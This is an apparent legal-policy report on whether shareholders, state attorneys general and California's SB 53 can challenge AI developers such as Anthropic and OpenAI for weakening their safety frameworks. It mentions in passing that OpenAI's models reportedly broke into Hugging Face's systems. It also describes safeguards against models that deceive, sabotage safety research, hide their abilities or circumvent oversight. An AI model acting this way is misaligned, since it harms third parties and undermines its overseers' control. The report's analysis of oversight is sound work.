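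A challenger can rebut the presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal stake in it or were beholden to someone who did. A challenger can also show that the directors grossly failed to inform themselves or acted in bad faith. Directors act in bad faith when they pursue some purpose other than the company's good, intend to break the law, or knowingly ignore a duty. If the challenger proves a conflict of interest, the directors usually have to prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company. Judges developed that standard mainly for deals with a price, and it is hard to say how they would apply it to a safety policy.

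### The duty to keep watch

Directors can also breach the duty of loyalty by failing to act. Under *Caremark* (1996), they are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's main compliance risks to the board, or if they had a system and consciously ignored its warnings. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety.

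Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 Max crashes, which settled for $237.5 million in 2021. However, Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that the Court of Chancery dismissed a later suit over the problems that led to a door plug blowing out of an Alaska Airlines plane in 2024.

*Caremark* claims are mainly about obeying the law. Judges have been reluctant to make directors pay for taking too much business risk, and dropping a voluntary promise does not by itself break the law. The claim would be stronger if directors knew that the company was violating a statute, such as California's requirement that large developers follow their published frameworks. Even then, the usual remedy is for directors or their insurers to pay the company after the damage, which would not restore a promise to pause.

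Akerman lawyers write in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that no final Delaware decision has applied *Caremark* to failures of AI governance. Shareholders have sued the directors of Alphabet and Apple over AI, but both suits are in California federal court and focus on how the companies obtained training data (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*; Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*).

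A board is at greater risk of a *Caremark* claim when it is uninformed than when it makes an unpopular choice. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he has seen no explicit requirement that a decision such as releasing a dangerous model go to Anthropic's board. Executives may reasonably make such decisions, but directors who never received reports about them would risk a claim.

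### What a public benefit corporation adds

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its certificate. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. The statute does not rank the three. (OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors must consider only its mission when they decide safety questions.)

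The balancing duty is a less promising basis for challenging a weaker safety policy than it looks, because the statute protects directors who balance badly. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director with no conflict does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under the rules that shield directors from personal liability.

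The public cannot enforce the duty. The board may have to balance the interests of someone who fears a catastrophe, but the statute gives that person no claim if the board ignores them. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of the Trust that the corporate form gives directors "legal latitude" to consider the public without making them directly accountable for doing so. Outsiders who want to sue over safety therefore need some other law. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic and four other developers under California law in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

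Only shareholders can sue over the balance. On the day they file, they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At the valuation of $965 billion that Anthropic (2026) announced in May, 2% was worth about $19 billion. After the company listed on 19 November, at a value of $1.5 trillion according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026), the $2 million threshold applied. At the offering price of $83 that Anthropic (2026) set, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A wealthy individual or a small fund could meet that requirement.

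No Delaware court appears to have set aside a decision in a reported case because the board balanced competing interests badly. Shareholders may still get some evidence from the company, since a public benefit corporation must report to them at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress and how well it has done.

### A shareholder's complaint about version 3.0

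A shareholder suit over the February 2026 vote would probably be derivative, meaning the shareholder sues on the company's behalf for a wrong done to the company. Delaware requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned shares at the time of the decision, so people who first bought in the November offering could not challenge this vote, though they could challenge a later amendment. An early investor or employee who held shares at the time of the vote could sue. The plaintiff must also ask the board to bring the claim itself, or show that at least half of the directors could not consider that request impartially. Many derivative suits fail at this step.

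The complaint would allege that the directors acted disloyally or in bad faith and failed to balance the interests they must consider. On what is publicly known, it would very likely fail. Anthropic gave its reasons publicly, and informed outsiders such as Williams and Freund accepted the change on balance, so it would be hard to argue that no person of sound judgment would approve it. The plaintiff could point out that Anthropic raised $65 billion three months later and that a promise to pause might have worried investors, but raising money is an ordinary business purpose, and the directors' shareholdings do not by themselves show a conflict of interest.

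The plaintiff would have a much stronger case on other, purely hypothetical facts. If tests in January had shown a model in training to be dangerous enough to trigger the old pause, and executives had hidden the results while telling the board that the science of testing was too immature, the directors would have voted without the fact they most needed. The plaintiff could then cite *Bäcker*. If the directors had known about the results and approved a false explanation, the plaintiff could allege bad faith. Under *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), Delaware directors breach their duties if they knowingly give shareholders false information, even when they are not asking for a vote. A secret payment to directors if the model launched by a certain date would also create a kind of conflict of interest that owning shares does not.

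A plaintiff would need internal documents to prove any of this. Shareholders can ask for board minutes and similar records before they sue, but they must give a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. The Disney shareholder failed to do so. The timing of an amendment would probably not be enough without other evidence, such as a whistleblower's account.

If the plaintiff proved bad faith, a judge could set the amendment aside and stop the company from relying on it until directors without a conflict had considered the full facts. Those directors might then adopt the same text. The judge could also make disloyal directors compensate the company, but the plaintiff would have to show that the company itself had lost money, and a danger to the public might not have cost it anything yet. An order to pause training is much less likely, since the judge would be making the board's decision. A plaintiff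 would also struggle to sue beforehand, as the Chris-Craft shareholders did before the disputed meeting, because Anthropic need only publish an amendment by the day it takes effect.

### A reserve power, or judges as safety managers?

Some lawyers read *Schnell* more broadly. *It Is More Than Conceivable*, a post on a corporate law blog, quotes the law professor Stephen Bainbridge describing equity as a safeguard against directors who exploit the literal terms of a statute. On this reading, judges hold a reserve power over any abuse of corporate machinery, though they have most often needed it in disputes over elections. The justices in *Coster* gave this view a little support when they called it "a bit hyperbolic" to limit *Schnell* to threats to the fabric of the law.

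The usual advice to unhappy shareholders, to sell or to vote the directors out, is also less helpful at Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports the company's warning that its structure may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors. Chancery judges also regularly examine directors' motives, and they can decide whether the board's stated reason was its real one without knowing how to test a model for weapons knowledge.

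That argument is persuasive when the stated reason is a pretext, but the duty of loyalty already covers most such cases. If the board was honest, the judge would have to decide whether version 3.0 accepted too much risk, and neither *Schnell* nor *Coster* gives guidance on that. The court in *Schnell* could restore the old meeting date without deciding who would run Chris-Craft best, but a court that restored version 2.2 would be choosing one of Anthropic's safety policies over another.

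If judges had the broader power to reverse an honest decision to weaken a safety policy because they found it unfair, investors could invoke that power too. Anthropic's November pause on releasing new models presumably cost it some revenue, and a shareholder could ask a court to reverse the pause as unfair. The business judgment rule currently protects both decisions.

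## What can an attorney general do when a charity controls the developer?

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI by appointing the directors of the public benefit corporation that builds and sells OpenAI's models. Because a charity has no shareholders, the law makes its directors answer to a state attorney general, which gives the public a representative it doesn't have at Anthropic. Most critics of a weakened safety promise can't sue because they don't own shares or haven't suffered an injury, but the attorney general can sue the charity's directors without meeting either requirement.

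### Why charities answer to the state

English and American law has long left the enforcement of charitable purposes mainly to the attorney general, because a charity has no shareholders with a reason to sue if its directors misuse its money. The people it exists to help may number in the millions, each with very little at stake, and donors usually lose their say once they have made an unconditional gift.

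The attorneys general of Delaware and California both supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, because it is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in San Francisco. California's charity statute, the Supervision Act, covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

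Charity law can also be stricter than corporate law about changes a board had the power to make. A business can usually change its line of work if its board and shareholders agree, but a charity holds its assets for a purpose, and a court can stop the board from abandoning that purpose. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California nonprofit leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on neighbourhood clinics. The Court of Appeal held that the nonprofit's founding documents committed it to running a hospital, even though clinics are also charitable. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of trustees sue to stop the majority from turning an osteopathic college into a conventional medical school.

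But a safety framework is much more detailed than a charitable purpose. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI could rewrite every test and threshold in its Preparedness Framework without changing that mission. An attorney general who wanted more control than the mission provides would have to negotiate for it.

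### What OpenAI agreed with California

State attorneys general got a chance to negotiate with OpenAI when it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. Under pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Both officials let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025 in return for about twenty commitments.

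The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with the nonprofit. Under clause 2, the nonprofit keeps control of the company for as long as it holds the Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The nonprofit can also remove directors. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove them too, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

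Under clause 7, the company needs the nonprofit's written consent to change its stated mission, amend its corporate governance guidelines, sell itself, issue more Class N shares, create most new kinds of shares with votes on directors, or alter its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. The list doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework.

Clause 8 concerns directors' reasons. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation replaces the usual balancing with a duty to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who voted to loosen a safeguard because investors wanted an earlier launch would break this rule, but one who did so because a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead probably would not. Anthropic made roughly the second argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

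The rule also protects safety only to the extent that the mission does. Claims Journal (2026) reported criticism that neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. But in her announcement, Jennings described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. A court would probably agree that AI that causes a catastrophe does not benefit humanity, but it would have more trouble deciding how much risk the mission allows.

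Clauses 9 to 11 concern the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors who oversee how the company develops and releases models. The company and the nonprofit must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with its practice before the restructuring. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its papers. Clause 11 lets the committee require safeguards or halt a release even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, so the committee can stop a model that passes every test in the Preparedness Framework.

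The attorney general's own rights are mostly to information. Clause 11 requires the nonprofit to give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but does not say how far in advance. Clause 19 requires at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of the company's mission or control, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Under clause 20, an incomplete notice does not count as filed, so the attorney general could delay a change by asking for missing facts. The nonprofit also pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review it.

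Under clause 24, the Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes between the two sides. Clause 27 allows termination only if both agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot drop the memorandum the way it can drop a promise in its own framework. But the memorandum sets no penalties, so in that respect it is weaker than a typical consent order. An attorney general would have to ask a judge for an injunction or another remedy, and would have a clearer claim against the nonprofit, which signed the memorandum, than against the company it controls.

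### Notice, consent and veto

Under the memorandum, most of the consent rights belong to the nonprofit, and the power to stop a release belongs to the committee. The memorandum is easy to misread as giving California a veto over OpenAI's safety decisions because its notice, consent and veto rights appear close together.

| Change or decision | What the attorney general receives | Who can refuse it |
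| --- | --- | --- |
| The company changes its stated mission | 21 days' notice | The nonprofit |
| The company materially reduces the Class N rights | 21 days' notice | The nonprofit |
| The nonprofit changes the committee's authority | Advance notice, with no fixed period | No outside body, though a court may enforce clause 11 |
| The two sides amend the committee's contract | A copy of any material amendment, "promptly" | Either side |
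| The company releases a model | Nothing specific | The committee |
| The company rewrites the Preparedness Framework | Nothing specific | Probably the committee |

Clause 20 lets the attorney general recover the cost of "making the determination". This more likely refers to deciding whether to object or sue than to a power to decide whether a change goes ahead, since no clause defines the determination or specifies what follows from a negative one.

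The nonprofit's consent is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because nearly the same people request it and give it. In September 2026 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards owe different duties in each role, and clause 21 requires annual training on the difference, but an attorney general may reasonably doubt that training is enough.

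Delaware secured nearly the same commitments as California in a statement of no objection. Jennings's announcement includes the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases and advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". It does not mention any power to approve or reject changes to OpenAI's safety framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had criticised the restructuring, compared the two states' documents paragraph by paragraph and found few substantive differences. Only California obtained promises about keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in the state.

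Delaware's supervision would still matter if California's attorney general lost interest. Several opening paragraphs of California's memorandum are about the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings, and an attorney general might hesitate to sue a company that could threaten to leave the state. Nobody can normally force an attorney general to act, and under clause 27 a future attorney general could agree to end the memorandum.

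### If OpenAI rewrites a threshold

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model once it reaches "critical" capability in biological and chemical research, cyber operations or AI research. Suppose OpenAI narrowed its definition of critical cyber capability so that it could keep training a model it would otherwise have had to stop developing.

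The company would not have to give 21 days' notice, because neither its mission nor the Class N shares would change. It would also not have to give notice under clause 11, because the committee's powers would stay the same. The attorney general might first learn of the change at a quarterly meeting with senior executives under clause 18, or from OpenAI's website.

The committee could probably refuse the change, since rewriting a threshold looks like a company action "relating to safety and security". But the exact scope of its approval right depends on a contract and a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. It is also unclear whether the committee could order OpenAI to stop training on its own initiative. Clause 11 lets it require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", and OpenAI could argue that halting a release is the most the committee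 can do.

If the committee accepted the new threshold, the attorney general would have to show that someone had breached a duty. The company's directors might have weighed profits despite clause 8, or the committee's members might have put the company's commercial interests ahead of the nonprofit's mission. Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which might bias the committee towards speed.

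Judges generally defer to honest, informed decisions by charity directors, much as they do to those by company directors. But the attorney general can investigate more easily than the Disney shareholder could, because California's charity statute lets the attorney general demand documents and testimony to find out whether a charity is carrying out its purposes.

If emails showed that OpenAI had loosened the threshold to meet a launch date its investors wanted, a court could set the change aside or order the directors to decide again, considering only the mission. The directors could still adopt the same text. Without such evidence, the attorney general would probably lose, because the memorandum contains no promise to keep the thresholds the same.

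### If OpenAI weakens the committee

Suppose instead that the nonprofit's board replaces the committee's power to halt a release with a power to delay it by thirty days. This change does require advance notice, and the attorney general would have a much better case. Clause 11 states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, and a committee that can only delay them doesn't have that authority.

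OpenAI's best reply would rely on the next sentence of the same clause, which requires notice of material changes to the committee's authority. OpenAI could argue that this requirement would be pointless if it had promised never to make such changes. A court could give effect to both sentences by letting the nonprofit change the committee's other powers after giving notice, but requiring it to preserve the power to halt releases. This seems the better reading, because the alternative would let OpenAI cancel a central promise just by giving notice.

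The attorney general could ask the San Francisco court for an injunction before the change took effect, though a very short notice period would make that difficult. If the court accepted the attorney general's reading, it could order the nonprofit to leave the committee's power in place. Critics of Anthropic's version 3.0 have no remedy this strong, but, as with entrenchment, the court could grant it only because the change would be unlawful.

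OpenAI also made a more general safety promise in its Charter, a statement of principles that clause 4 requires the company to publish. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Clause 4 identifies the Charter by its web address and doesn't require notice or consent before OpenAI edits it. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI agreed to the text as it stood in October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise would have to be in the company's certificate to be legally binding.

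### Has the committee used its powers?

Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But he did not give enough detail to show what risks the committee had found, and because the company cooperated, nobody yet knows what would happen if it refused.

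Not For Private Gain was much more critical in its September 2026 report. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which clause 14 required by late October. The two directors it had added sat on both boards and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The chair of both boards, Bret Taylor, had testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety", even though the nonprofit's committee can halt the company's releases.

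The report also criticised OpenAI for leaving the Preparedness Framework unrevised since April 2025, despite a promise to review it at least once a year. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for regulators in May. It had decided that its forthcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities before it had written down the safeguards for such a model. This should also concern people who worry about sudden weakening of safety frameworks, because a developer can let a framework go out of date without amending it, and the memorandum does not require notice of that.

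The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, citing the July 2026 disclosure that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Although the incident shows poor safety decisions, it does not show that directors made them to benefit investors, and the coalition acknowledged that it didn't know whether the committee had played any part. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the report. It had said earlier that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, and that the company would slow training while it added safeguards and updated the framework.

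The Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the incident in August, accusing the company of putting the public at risk. California and Delaware, the two states to which OpenAI made its commitments, did not sign the letter.

A stock market listing would put more pressure on the nonprofit's control. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company has begun going public. Under clause 7, the company generally needs the nonprofit's consent to create new shares that can vote on directors, and the attorney general would receive 21 days' notice of any material cut in the Class N rights. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that those rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

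### Elon Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, tried to do the attorney general's job himself. In *Musk v. Altman*, which he filed in federal court in August 2024, he accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives property on terms that require the recipient to use it for a specific charitable purpose. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he claimed he gave the money on two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit.

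Musk's right to sue depended on the conditions attached to his donations. Fortune (2025) explained that if he had made ordinary gifts, he had no more standing than any other member of the public. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial because she considered the existence of a trust "a toss-up" (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). But she indicated that if there was a trust, the balance of fairness would favour stopping the conversion. A donor with clear written conditions might therefore have obtained an injunction against the restructuring, even though OpenAI's board had the formal power to approve it.

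Delaware's attorney general filed her own brief at that stage (*A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*). OpenAI (2025) later asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that Musk lacked standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. The judge refused in January 2026. She also rejected the argument that Musk had lost the right to sue by donating through an intermediary.

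The jury decided the case on timing, though much of the three-week trial concerned who had betrayed whom in OpenAI's early years. Musk had three years to bring a charitable trust claim, so the jury had to decide whether he should have sued before August 2024. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports the dates each side relied on. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits.

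On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Musk had wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust.

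The court never decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust, or whether OpenAI had breached it. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, "because creating a precedent to loot charities is incredibly destructive" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested he would struggle, since the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. By early December 2026 there was no reported ruling on an appeal.

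The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* treats the case as a warning about relying on private individuals to police nonprofits. A donor who objected to a change in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have an even harder case than Musk, because they would need evidence that they gave money on the condition that OpenAI keep those particular safeguards.

The attorney general would not need such a condition and would have longer to sue, because California allows ten years for claims over charitable assets. But the attorney general has largely given up the objection Musk pressed. In clause 22 of the memorandum, California agreed not to oppose the restructuring, provided OpenAI had supplied accurate and complete information.

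## Do California's and New York's AI laws let a regulator reject a change?

OpenAI's agreement with California binds only OpenAI, but the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers every large AI developer. The act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks but does not let any official reject a change to those frameworks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not let officials reject changes either.

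### What SB 53 requires

The Act's main duties apply to large frontier developers (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act requires the framework to describe ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and how the company updates the framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification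 within 30 days.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages that risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were both honest and reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the attorney general can sue for a violation. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The Act provides for injunctions to protect whistleblowers, but not to make a company keep or restore a safety commitment. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, but it has no power over the frameworks.

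### Binding until the company changes it

The duty to comply is stronger than a voluntary promise because the attorney general can penalise a breach without having to show that there was a contract or a deceived customer. But a company only has to comply with its current framework, and the Act specifies which subjects a framework must cover, not how much safety the company must promise. If a developer used to promise outside testing for every model and now promises it only "where appropriate", it has still described its approach to outside testing, as the Act requires, and the attorney general cannot insist on the old wording.

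The first of two partial exceptions is a change that leaves out a required subject. If a developer deleted everything about the security of its model weights, it would no longer be publishing "a compliant document", and the attorney general could seek a penalty. The developer would probably put something back, but a paragraph describing weaker security than before would be enough to comply.

The other exception concerns the company's own amendment rule. A framework must describe how the company updates it, and the company must follow the framework, so skipping a promised step violates the Act. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, material updates go to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight". If OpenAI left out the committee, California could seek a penalty. To bind itself more firmly, a developer could promise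 90 days' notice before loosening any safeguard, and the state could then penalise it for breaking that promise. The developer could still remove the promise later by giving the notice once.

### Changing first and explaining later

The Act sets a deadline for publishing a modification but no waiting period before it takes effect. A developer can therefore adopt a weaker framework, release a model under it the next day and explain the change a month later.

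It is less clear which version binds the developer between changing its framework and publishing the change. The attorney general could argue that the Act describes a single document that the developer both publishes and follows, so the old version binds until the new one is on the website. The developer would answer that a 30-day deadline for publishing a change makes little sense if the change has no effect before publication. The developer's reading seems slightly better, but a developer that told customers it was following its framework, while they could see only the old version, might be making a misleading statement.

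The Act does not define "material" either. A court might ask whether a reasonable reader would care about the change, much as courts in securities cases ask whether a reasonable investor would care about a fact. It might instead ask whether the change alters what the company has to do, which is closer to the test Zhu applied to individual commitments. Under that second test, weakening one clause could be a material change. The Act does not authorise the attorney general to define the term by regulation, so a court will probably have to define it in a lawsuit. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to matter well beyond the state. New York has copied the phrase without defining it.

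### How good must the justification be?

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes to satisfy SB 53, illustrates how little a developer may think it needs to write about a change. According to its changelog, which Zhu reproduces, version 1.1 of 2 March 2026 revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Anthropic may have published more at the time, but readers cannot tell from this entry whether any tier became stricter or looser. They also cannot check the three earlier versions, because Anthropic has withdrawn them from the site that hosted them. The Act does not require a company to keep old versions available.

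The attorney general could argue that a sentence that would fit almost any revision is not a justification. That seems right in an extreme case, such as a developer that removed a major safeguard and wrote only that it was "updating our approach". But the Act doesn't require the justification to be a good one or require a list of what changed, so a judge who wanted to reject a short but relevant explanation would have to invent the standard. Zhu found no fall in unannounced changes after the Act took effect, although the comparison rests on only eight revisions.

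A false justification is riskier for the company than a thin one. Suppose a developer said it had dropped a test because the test was unreliable, when its own scientists considered it reliable and executives wanted to meet a launch date. That would be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and the good-faith exception would not protect it. The case is harder if the company gives a true but minor reason and leaves out the main one. The attorney general could call that misleading, but would have to show that the omission mattered to readers.

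The proof would probably have to come from inside the company. The Act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents when they report a violation of the Act to the attorney general, if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. Directors who received such a report would find it harder to defend the justification later.

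The penalty for the false statement would still be at most $1 million, and the weaker framework would stay in force. A publicly traded company might worry more about claims that investors or consumers could bring with the same evidence under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and soon faced an allegation that could have become the first test of the Act. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI treated it as "high" in cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities,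 and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The system card had already set out this reading. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, though it admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on substitutes for one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

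OpenAI could have avoided most of this argument by amending the framework first. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the Act as letting a company choose its own plan, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". A company might also be able to weaken a rule by reinterpreting it, without editing the text. If OpenAI's reading was new, the system card arguably made a material modification to the framework, and OpenAI could have cited the card's explanation as its justification.

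The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something "some have claimed", and no official finding or penalty had become public by early December. The Midas Project made a second accusation that month, saying that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). That claim may be easier to prove, because it depends on whether a document exists rather than on how to interpret one.

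California's investigation of OpenAI concerns a different matter, the Hugging Face incident. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for information about it. SB 53 did not cover that hack, an omission that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, called a mistake (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the Act, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked for the law to cover models still in training. None of the amendments it describes would give the state a say over framework revisions.

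### Two documents instead of one

In its February accusation against OpenAI, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 made binding. OpenAI reportedly disputed the document's meaning but not its legal status. On 28 May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the company's framework under the Act. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law.

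Not For Private Gain compared the two documents and called the new one "watered-down". The clauses support that description.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A very dangerous model in development | OpenAI will stop developing it further at "critical" capability in biological or chemical research, cyber operations or AI research | OpenAI will not deploy it while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but makes no express promise to stop development |
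| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | It determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | It makes recommendations |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight |

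The last row may be a problem for OpenAI. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If the Frontier Governance Framework covers only that one risk, it is narrower than the Act requires, and the attorney general could argue that it does not comply. OpenAI could reply that the framework also mentions approving models for internal use.

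Nobody appears to have tested whether the switch itself met the legal requirements for changing a framework. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's statutory framework until May, replacing it was surely a material modification, and OpenAI owed the public a justification by 27 June. Its announcement says that the new document focuses on legal obligations, but not why particular promises were left out of it. An accusation like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would also be harder to make under the new framework, which promises only "appropriate" safeguards and has no specific rule for a model with high cyber risk.

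Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic separated its compliance framework from its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it announced the framework in December 2025, it wrote that the policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it. It also praised the Act there for ensuring that developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause training, which was in the voluntary policy.

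A company that can be fined for breaking a promise will be careful about what it promises, so it may reasonably want a second document for more ambitious or experimental plans. But keeping those plans separate removes most of what SB 53 seemed to offer anyone hoping to enforce them.

### Could the Act still reach the voluntary policy?

The attorney general's best argument comes from SB 53's definition of a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both fit that definition, whatever the companies call them. The legislature wrote in the Act's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks, and it can only have meant documents like these. It also told courts to interpret the Act liberally.

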